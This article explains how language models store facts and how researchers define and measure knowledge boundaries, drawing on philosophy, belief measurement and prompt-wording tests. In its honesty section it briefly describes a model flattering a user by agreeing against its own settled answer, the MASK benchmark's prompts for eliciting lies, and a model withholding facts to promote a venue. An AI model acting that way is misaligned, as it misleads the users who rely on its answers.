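# Knowledge boundaries of large language models: what it means for a model to know a fact, the types of known and unknown knowledge, and the link to truthfulness

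## How a language model stores facts and how it is questioned

The knowledge boundary of a large language model is the line between what the model knows and what it does not. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue any text it receives. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models and can answer questions about medicine, law or pop music without looking anything up. Some of their answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as fluently as a true one, so people who rely on these systems have good reason to ask where the boundary lies. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, criticized earlier work for defining the concept inadequately, and researchers still use several incompatible definitions. All of these definitions build on a few basic points about how a model learns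 and produces text.

### From text to weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this probability as Pr(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1}). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "I am sleepy. I start a pot of", where the most probable next token is "coffee".

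A language model computes with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, stresses that the network learns its patterns from the data and that nobody codes them by hand.

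A model learns facts in the same way. If the training text contains a sentence such as "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester", training on it shifts the weights slightly, so that "Boardwalk" becomes more probable after words like those that preceded it. Nobody enters the fact by hand, and the trained network has no table in which an engineer could look it up.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a broad corpus of books, articles and web pages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, better-chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining and differs only in its data; other methods reward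 outputs that graders prefer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that this later training mostly teaches a model to make better use of facts it learned in pretraining.

### From weights to an answer

The network yields probabilities, and some rule has to turn them into words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z_j is the network's raw score for token j, then at temperature t

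p_j = exp(z_j / t) / Σ_k exp(z_k / t).

At temperature t = 1, the probabilities stay as the network computed them. As t approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution.

Suppose a model is asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, and it gives the correct answer, Oasis, a probability of 0.5, Happy Mondays 0.3 and the Stone Roses 0.2 (treating each name as one token). Greedy decoding produces "Oasis" every time. Sampling produces it half the time at temperature 1, about 66% of the time at temperature 0.5, and about 42% at temperature 2. If the probabilities for Oasis and Happy Mondays were swapped, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would still be right 30% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what the weights contain, which is why Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers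 to each question.

Many recent models also write intermediate text before the final answer. Calderon and colleagues call this "thinking", whether the model was specially trained to do it or is an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step. Thinking can change the answer even to a question that requires no reasoning, such as where a band played its first gig. The model may first write down what it has stored about the band's early days in Manchester, and the probabilities for the venue then depend on that text too.

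### Weights, prompt and tools

Parametric knowledge is information in a model's trained weights. A model can also use text in the prompt, such as an article the user pastes in, or fetch material with a tool such as a search engine. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes parametric models, which use only their weights, from tool-augmented ones, and notes that tools in effect expand the knowledge boundary.

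Researchers measure what a model's weights store by testing it without other sources of information. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) fine-tuned models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer questions with no accompanying text and no search, and called the task closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. Removing this material matters because a prompt can mislead a model as well as help it. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* collects studies in which false or merely irrelevant context led models to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise get right.

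Usually nobody outside the developer can check whether a fact was in a model's training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could check because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pretraining corpus, some 97 million web documents, is public. They searched the corpus for documents that answered questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and found at least one for about two thirds of the Natural Questions items. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters, answering closed-book, was right on about 20% of those items and 0.8% of the rest. With the relevant passage in the prompt, its score on the items with an answer in the corpus rose to about 47%.

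The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on closed-book questions when the answer occurred in more than fifty documents as when it occurred in at most five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, scored below 1% even on questions whose answers were in the corpus. Gu and colleagues suggest that such models lack the capacity to memorise, but the same models scored only 2 to 3% on Natural Questions even when given the relevant passage, so they may just be bad at answering questions.

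Theory also predicts errors on rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any fine-tuning. The venue of a band's first gig is similarly arbitrary, since nothing else about Oasis implies that they first played at the Boardwalk.

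*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on anonymised text, which removes the facts but keeps the language. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters answered 40.3% of the items in LAMA, a test of simple facts, after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text. On questions that came with a passage, the anonymised training improved the match between confidence and accuracy. A model's skill at using a text is therefore largely separable from its stock of facts, and the knowledge boundary concerns the stock of facts.

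### One fact, four questions

Databases and many older tests write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Oasis, played first gig at, the Boardwalk). A program can turn thousands of these triples into questions with a template, but some facts don't fit the form well. For example, Calderon and colleagues ask which condition caused a person named Erika Nordby to spend two hours without a heartbeat before she was revived, which is hard to express as a simple relation. They treat a fact as a whole proposition that links two entities, and use the terms subject and object only to mark the order in which the source text mentions them. The answer to a direct question is the object, and the answer to a reversed question is the subject.

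Reversed questions need careful wording, because many films may premiere at one festival and several bands may debut at one club. The question needs some added detail that leaves a single right answer without giving it away. In the question about Oasis, that detail is the word "famous".

Imagine a model that responds to the Oasis fact as follows.

| Kind of question | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
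| Direct | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk (right) |
| Direct, in another wording | Which venue hosted the live debut of Oasis? | King Tut's Wah Wah Hut (wrong) |
| Reversed | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Happy Mondays (wrong) |
| Reversed, with a list | The same question, with a choice of Oasis, Happy Mondays, the Stone Roses and James | Oasis (right) |

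King Tut's is a natural mistake because the head of the band's future record label first saw them play at that Glasgow club in 1993. The model in this example is imaginary, but its failure on the reversed question is common. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, and 12 did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves. None did clearly worse when they could pick the answer from a list.

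The evidence on rewording is less clear. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which slight changes to a prompt caused large drops in performance. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely to the source with more conversational versions and found no significant difference. But they compared overall distributions, which can match even when the results for individual facts change in opposite directions.

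Whether the imaginary model's four answers show that it knows where Oasis first played depends on the definition of knowing. The model knows the fact if one right answer is enough, but not if it must answer correctly in every wording. Another approach is to ask each question a hundred times and report a degree of knowledge, or to ignore the model's answers and look for a signal inside the network. Calderon and colleagues distinguish storing a fact from being able to recall it, so one could also say that the model has stored the fact but cannot always recall it. Each of these definitions is backed by serious research.

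### Hallucination, truthfulness and honesty

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Some writers also include answers that contradict the prompt, such as miscounting the letters in a word the user has typed. Yona and colleagues would reserve the term for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. When used without qualification, the word means a factual error about the world.

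A model is truthful if it avoids saying false things, and honest if it says what it believes without claiming more confidence than it has. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever the model treats as true, such as the answer it keeps giving when nothing in the prompt pushes it either way.

Suppose a model's settled answer is that Oasis made their debut at King Tut's. When it tells a user this, it is being honest, but the statement is false, because the debut was at the Boardwalk. If a second user insists that the answer is the Boardwalk and the model agrees to please them, its statement is true, but it is being dishonest because its settled answer has not changed.

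*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It uses one prompt to obtain a model's belief and another, designed to elicit a lie, to obtain its statement. It counts a statement that doesn't match the belief as a lie, and a belief that doesn't match the facts as an inaccuracy. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

That test requires a belief for comparison. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true. Researchers therefore need to establish what a model knows before they can ask whether it is honest. *Truthful AI* (2021) avoids this problem by defining a lie by its function, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth. This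 definition helps with sales talk and propaganda, but not with the birthday example, because no one gains from the wrong date.

A user who reads the false claim "Oasis played their first gig at King Tut's" cannot tell why the model made it. The model may never have learned the correct fact, or it may have the fact in its weights but fail to produce it for this particular wording. It may also produce the fact readily in other conversations but withhold it here because a company has instructed it to promote the Glasgow club. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or wider training data for facts that are missing, and better fine-tuning or more thinking for facts that are present but out of reach. Adding more Manchester club history to the training data would correct the error if the model lacked the fact, but not if it was following instructions to promote the club.

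## What it takes to know something: five accounts from philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates and a young mathematician consider and reject the idea that knowledge is true judgement. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five modern accounts from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, as conditions that a language model can meet or fail. The accounts differ on cases like the imaginary model that places Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk when prompted with one wording and at King Tut's when prompted with another.

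### The five definitions

Most of the definitions involve belief, so Fierro and colleagues define that first. A model believes a proposition p (a statement that is either true or false) if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because models assign a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. For example, a model believes that Oasis started at the Boardwalk if it assigns that venue much higher confidence than King Tut's and the other alternatives.

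Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is simply true belief. But Sartwell has a demanding idea of belief, on which nobody can hold a belief in isolation from others. Fierro and colleagues therefore define a stronger state, belief⁺. A model believes⁺ p if

1. it believes p,
2. it believes every q that follows from p, and
3. it believes no q that implies that p is false.

A model knows p if p is true and the model believes⁺ p. A tester has to ask about p, what follows from p, and statements that conflict with p. The imaginary model fails because a debut at King Tut's rules out a debut at the Boardwalk.

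Justified true belief, the textbook definition of knowledge, drops the consistency conditions and requires a reason for the belief instead. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table if she counted them. Fierro and colleagues credit this account to Robert Nozick, although he is better known for trying to define knowledge without justification. They count a model's belief as justified if people can partly interpret how the model arrived at it. The tester must trace the answer to a training document that plainly states p, or to sound reasoning that leads to p.

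Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. In the version for language models, a model knows p if its "knowledge bank" includes p. If the bank is the whole model, then the model knows everything it outputs, including falsehoods. Williamson would be unlikely to accept this, since he holds that nobody can know a falsehood. The bank could also be a separate component that holds only facts. Some researchers have added such a component to a model, but Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found one that formed during training, and they advise using other definitions.

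For Linda Zagzebski, knowledge is belief that comes from intellectual virtue: the knower aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. On this account, a model knows p only if p is true and the model believes it from a cause "motivated only by truthfulness". It is hard to say what this means for a neural network. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text, or whether it recalled the answer rather than guessed it. One group of researchers has partly done this by discarding facts that a model still gets right when the essential part of the question is missing. For example, a model that answers "the Boardwalk" without being told which band the question is about is guessing.

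In J. L. Austin's account, the most practical of the five, knowledge is belief that proves successful over time. A model that knows p should therefore also be right about relevant matters that follow from p, at least most of the time. Fierro and colleagues suggest 95% as a possible threshold. For example, if engineers edit a model to place the footballer Lionel Messi at a new club, they can check whether it also updates his league and the country where he lives.

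### What Llama-3 knows about platypuses

Fierro and colleagues tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, using greedy decoding. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. When prompted for a step-by-step explanation, it listed warm blood, fur and milk as reasons for calling platypuses mammals, and added that they belong to the monotremes, a group of mammals that lay eggs.

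| Account | Does the model know that platypuses are mammals? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True belief with consistency | No | If platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not, platypuses are not mammals |
| Justified true belief | Yes | The explanation supports the answer with correct facts |
| Basic state | Yes, but trivially | The model can state it |
| Intellectual virtue | Undecided | Nobody traced what caused the answer |
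| Predictive success | Yes | "Mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals, so it seldom misleads |

The "no" in the first row is doubtful. In ordinary English, "mammals do not lay eggs" allows for exceptions, like "birds fly", so a biology teacher might say it without contradicting the facts about platypuses. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a better test. The definition also gives an odd result if the model really believes that no mammal lays eggs. Because of this one false belief, the model would not count as knowing that platypuses are mammals or, by the same reasoning, that they lay eggs.

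The "yes" for justification is also uncertain, because the explanation came from a separate prompt. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) warn that a model's decision is easy to justify in a way that does not match how the model made it.

Taken literally, the demand that a knower believe everything that follows is too strong for people as well. Anyone who accepts Euclid's axioms would have to believe Pythagoras's theorem before ever hearing of it. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful. Austin's account similarly tests only relevant consequences and tolerates some errors. Someone then has to decide which consequences are relevant, and that depends on the use. For example, an app that sorts animals into classes needs different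 consequences from one that plans a breeding programme.

### Lucky guesses and Gettier cases

A lucky guess is not knowledge, and the accounts explain this differently. Sartwell says that a guess is not a belief, while defenders of justification say that the guesser has no reason for the answer. Guessing is a practical problem in testing language models, because a model that picks at random from Oasis, Happy Mondays, the Stone Roses and James will be right a quarter of the time, and a scoring program will mark those answers correct.

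Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still be right by luck. In one well-known case, John sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a real sheep is standing out of sight. Zagzebski describes a judge who follows every proper procedure but, misled by fabricated evidence, finds an innocent man guilty. Someone has secretly put the real killer in the accused man's place, so the judge sentences the right man. On Zagzebski's account this was not an act of virtue, because the judge's good conduct is not why the right man went to prison.

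The same can happen to a language model. Suppose an article in the training text confuses Oasis with another Manchester band that made its debut at the Boardwalk, and a model learned the venue only from this article. The model could answer correctly and with high confidence however the question was worded, and even cite the article. To discover the problem, a tester would have to find the article and notice the mistake.

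Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, respond to lucky evidence, meaning explanations that reach the right answer to a science question through guesswork or vague memory. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose from 67% with no evidence to 85% with lucky evidence, about the same as with a proper explanation. Its stated confidence stayed near 0.84, whereas a proper explanation raised it to 0.94. This apparently sensible caution depended on how confidence was measured. When Kim and colleagues used token probabilities or repeated sampling instead, lucky evidence affected confidence in much the same way as sound evidence.

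### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. The respondents read an invented story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated the five accounts. Intellectual virtue had the most support, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it. The two groups differed on true belief, with which 49% of philosophers disagreed and 52% of computer scientists agreed. Predictive success is close to how engineers test models, but 60% of philosophers rejected it.

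When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups thought models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

The sample was small, with about 38 computer scientists, so the difference between 31% and 34% is one person. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and their own contacts, which favours people who already care about the topic. The survey also left out the requirement to believe whatever follows from p, which may have made true belief seem too easy a standard to the philosophers. The answers concern models from 2024 or earlier.

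### Can a word predictor have beliefs?

A common argument that language models know nothing has four premises:

1. Whoever knows p believes p.
2. Only something that can tell truth from falsehood has beliefs.
3. A language model only predicts which words come next.
4. Something that only predicts words cannot tell truth from falsehood.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues against saying that a bare language model, or a simple chatbot built on one, knows facts. A model may continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but it also continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", and it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia knows it. Shanahan does not rule out that some larger system could have beliefs.

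Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reject the fourth premise. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Telling true from false could likewise help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein later drew a parallel with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and made them track the truth in many areas as a by-product. This reply shows only that a word predictor could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann call it a largely empirical question whether any model does.

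*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes an argument that the investor example doesn't answer. The paper grants that a model represents the world, perhaps even accurately, but argues that this doesn't amount to belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who only imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. In a pretrained model, the paper argues, an internal state is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting its training text. A false picture of the world that improved those predictions would not be defective, so it isn't a belief.

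Hofweber and colleagues limit this conclusion to models that have had only pretraining. During fine-tuning, human raters can reward true answers, and truth may then become part of what the internal states are for. The researchers concede that raters actually reward answers they believe are true. The biological parallel also raises a problem for the original argument, because if what counts as an error in a state depends on the process that shaped it, human beliefs would be judged by reproductive success rather than truth.

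Other writers keep some notion of knowledge but drop belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge. A chatbot that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified claim, regardless of its internal states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without humanlike understanding. Goddu and colleagues object that even calling this knowledge misleads people about the technology's limits.

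Another objection is that even if models have beliefs, they can't justify them. Models can give reasons and cite sources, but a reason written on request may have had nothing to do with the answer. People often do no better. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France couldn't say where they learned it. If a reliable way of forming beliefs is enough for justification, a model's record could provide it, for example if the model is right 95% of the time when it gives answers of a certain kind with 95% confidence. Fierro and colleagues mention a similar proposal. It works better for a class of questions than for any single answer, since the 5% that are wrong come with the same confidence.

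### Evidence of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating an internal state of a model as a belief. The state should be mostly right about things the model ought to know (accuracy), and it should be logically consistent and stay the same when a statement is reworded (coherence). It should also take the same form across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when producing text (use). Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's activations failed when sentences contained "not". Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report better results for large models. Accuracy was strong, and altering the activations reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the classifiers on varied data.

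Evidence can also come from behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions whether internal representations can count as beliefs if they do not guide behaviour stably across prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this stability. They collected 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed

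logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The slope β_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers were incoherent, no single number could predict them. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These models were also more easily swayed by framing, and often required more confidence to bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

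This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing capable models, but weaker evidence about stored facts, because the cases required judgement about information in the prompt. Beliefs also varied between runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason before giving a probability, about half of the variation for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote. Such a belief depends partly on the particular conversation, whereas the knowledge boundary concerns the weights.

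### Does high probability amount to belief?

A token's probability describes how a text is likely to continue, and a belief is about the world. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and of disagreeing, ds(p), and define the strength of the model's belief as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

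Suppose we ask a model whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and it assigns a probability of 0.36 to forms of "yes", 0.04 to forms of "no" and 0.60 to evasive replies. The strength of its belief is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. Dividing by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" keeps evasive replies from being counted as doubt. The method fails if the model has learned to lie, since it measures only what the model would answer. Asking the model to state a probability also works fairly well. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, this single number had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

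Even with an accurate measure of confidence, we must still decide how much confidence counts as belief, and the platypus example shows why. The statements "platypuses are mammals", "platypuses lay eggs" and "no mammal lays eggs" cannot all be true, but any two can. A coherent reasoner could therefore give each a probability of 2/3. If anything above 0.6 counts as belief, this reasoner believes all three and contradicts itself without having made a mistake. If belief requires 0.9, no coherent reasoner can believe all three. Fierro and colleagues took only the model's most probable answers, so their test could not distinguish a firm contradiction from mild uncertainty.

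High confidence doesn't guarantee truth either. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo false evidence on grade-school maths problems, it was right 2% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 0.93.

### What engineers' tests keep

Most tests of stored knowledge require truth but set a very low bar for belief. The LAMA test turns facts from a database into fill-in-the-blank sentences, and credits a model with a fact if it fills the blank correctly for a single wording. Later tests also require some stability. Some require correct answers across several wordings, and others check a few consequences of the fact, as with Messi's league. These tests check a small sample of the endless list of things that belief⁺ requires.

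Engineers have mostly dropped justification. Herrmann and Levinstein defend a similar choice in their own conditions, which require accuracy instead of reasonableness. Testers can check whether an answer is true much more easily than they can work out what a model should have concluded from training on a large part of the internet. But without a test for justification, a model can get credit for a fact it learned from a muddled article. Someone who only wants to know where Oasis first played may not mind, as long as the model keeps giving the right answer however they phrase the question.

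## Defining the boundary by the wordings a model answers correctly

One definition of the knowledge boundary relies only on testing whether a model correctly answers different wordings of a question. It sorts facts by whether the model answers correctly in every wording, in some wordings or in none.

### Why one question is a poor test

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, knew that Microsoft makes DirectX, a technology for games. For "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 0.35 and Microsoft about 0.11. For "___ released the DirectX", Microsoft came first with 0.17. A tester who tried only the first sentence would have concluded that BERT did not know the answer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the score from any single prompt is a lower bound on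 what a model knows. They mined more prompts from Wikipedia, made others by translating a prompt into German and back, and combined the results. This raised BERT's accuracy on the LAMA test from 31.1% to 39.6%.

Much newer models have the same weakness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four tests, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and tested 13 models on them without random sampling. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time in the original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. But it was right in every wording for only 25.0% of the questions, and in at least one for 49.2%. Taking the majority verdict across wordings moved about 4% of all questions from right to not right and about 4% the other way, so the overall score hardly changed.

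Some of this variation comes from how willing a model is to answer. GPT-4o declined 56% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and 64% on average across wordings, but a model that declines may still have the fact stored. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore warns that testing with a single prompt confuses stored knowledge with how a model follows instructions. Phrasing matters even more when the prompt contradicts the model's memory. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), two models gave the memorised answer 0% and 2% of the time under a standard question format, and 95% of the time under another.

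Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording on rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. They tested one model on science questions with 12 prompt templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with rule-based scoring and half a point with another language model as the judge. Human graders also checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions and gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 88% of the questions.

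That 88% is compatible with the newer results. In the data from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini was right in every wording for 8.4% of the SimpleQA questions and in no wording for 77.5%. Rewording therefore made no difference to correctness for about 86% of the questions, mostly because the model never got them right. Of the questions it got right at least once, it got only 37% right every time. The templates that Hua and colleagues used also varied the instructions and the answer format but did not change the question itself.

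### All wordings, some or none

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, build this variation into their definition. Let k be a fact and Θ a model. Q_k is the set of all wordings of the question about k, and A_k is the set of correct answers, including aliases. The tester picks a threshold ε above 0.5 and no greater than 1. The fact k is then

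- **prompt-agnostic** if P(a | q, Θ) > ε for every q in Q_k and every a in A_k,
- **unanswerable** if P(a | q, Θ) < ε for every q in Q_k and every a in A_k, and
- **prompt-sensitive** in all other cases.

Prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts lie inside the knowledge boundary, and unanswerable facts lie outside it. One successful wording is therefore enough. The imaginary model that is inconsistent about Oasis's debut knows where it took place, provided that "the Boardwalk" passes the threshold. (A later taxonomy separates facts that only this model lacks from matters that nobody knows, and other researchers grade facts by how often the model is right.)

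Suppose a model gives the correct answers the following probabilities in four wordings. The numbers are invented.

| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Oasis first played at the Boardwalk | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| The plant woad yields indigo | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The class of each fact depends on the threshold and on the wordings that the tester happens to try:

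| Test | Paris | Boardwalk | Indigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.6, wordings 1 to 3 | Prompt-agnostic | Prompt-agnostic | Unanswerable |
| ε = 0.6, all four wordings | Prompt-agnostic | Prompt-sensitive | Prompt-sensitive |
| ε = 0.55, all four wordings | Prompt-agnostic | Prompt-agnostic | Prompt-sensitive |
| ε = 0.95, all four wordings | Prompt-sensitive | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

At a fixed threshold, testing an extra wording can move a fact into the prompt-sensitive class but never out of it. So the more wordings a tester tries, the fewer facts remain that the model gets right with every wording or with none.

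A threshold above one half ensures that the right answer is more probable than all the wrong ones together, but it also excludes some answers the model gets right. BERT's best guess in "___ released the DirectX" was correct, yet its probability of 0.17 would fail any permitted threshold. Long answers can also fail because their token probabilities are multiplied. If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.85, the whole answer gets only 0.44, although greedy decoding would produce it every time. At ε = 1 every answer fails, since no probability exceeds 1. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues use a simpler test that counts a fact as inside the boundary if some suitable prompt gets the model to generate a correct answer.

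Aliases cause a worse problem. Suppose "the United Kingdom" and "Britain" are both correct answers to a question, and the model gives each a probability of 0.45. The model is right 90% of the time, but neither name passes the threshold, so the fact may count as unanswerable. Read literally, the definition also requires every alias of a prompt-agnostic fact to exceed ε. Two answers to one question can't both have a probability above one half, so no fact with two such aliases could be prompt-agnostic. Yin and colleagues may have meant to pair each wording with a single answer, as their notation suggests. A simple fix is to add the probabilities of all the aliases and compare the total with ε.

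Their own search uses the most probable alias instead. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) similarly scores each multiple-choice option by its most probable phrasing. In four large open-weight models, this narrowed the gap between scores on English and Spanish versions of the same questions. Using the most probable alias avoids penalizing a model for an awkward name, but it still underestimates the knowledge of a model that divides its probability between two good names.

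### Searching for the best wording

Nobody can try every wording, so Yin and colleagues search for the one that makes the correct answer most probable. If that wording fails, the others will too. Their method, projected gradient descent with constraints, starts from an ordinary question Q and is given the correct answer A in advance.

Words are hard to improve by small steps, because nothing lies halfway between "developed" and "released". Inside the model, however, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that an algorithm can adjust slightly. The search adjusts the embeddings of the prompt X so as to reduce a total loss with three parts:

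Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁ R(X, Q) + λ₂ δ(X).

L measures how far the model is from giving the target answer. If the answer is m tokens long and O is the model's output,

L(X, A) = min_j [ −log P(O_j … O_{j+m−1} = A) ].

The minimum over j means the answer may appear anywhere in the output, so the model can write a few words first. L falls towards zero as the probability of the answer approaches 1.

R is the penalty for drift in meaning:

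R(X, Q) = ‖h(X) − h(Q)‖₂.

Here h is the model's last-layer state after it reads the prompt and an end-of-text marker, and the double bars denote the distance between two such states. The search therefore relies on the tested model's own representation of meaning, which may be poor if the model is weak.

The remaining part, δ(X), adds up the distance from each adjusted embedding to the nearest real token. Without it, the search could move to points that don't correspond to any word. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

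Each round then runs as follows:

1. The model generates an output from the current prompt, and the algorithm computes Φ.
2. The algorithm moves every embedding a small step in the direction that reduces Φ most steeply.
3. If an embedding is now within a distance c of a real token, the algorithm replaces it with that token. Otherwise it leaves the embedding where it is for the next round.

Yin and colleagues allowed the search 25 rounds, and for most questions it found its best prompt within 15. In one successful case, it changed "The associated item of source code is" to "The early item of source code is a simple", a wording people would be unlikely to think of, and the model then gave the expected answer, "program".

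### What the search found in older models

The experiments used GPT-2, GPT-J, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, which are now old and have between 774 million and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of facts in ParaRel that were elicited from the models. ParaRel is a collection of facts with several hand-written wordings for each relation.

| Model | One plain wording | Any of the hand-written wordings | Search |
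|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9% | 18% | 48% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 41% | 56% |
| Vicuna | 34% | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA2 | 34% | 55% | 71% |

For LLaMA2, more than half of the improvement came from trying the wordings that people had already written. Putting four similar facts in the prompt as examples, and again counting a correct answer to any wording as a success, brought LLaMA2 to 67% without any search. Vicuna did as well with this method as with the search. For GPT-2, however, most of the gain came from the search. Either GPT-2 stored far more than normal questions could retrieve, or the search led it to answers it had not stored.

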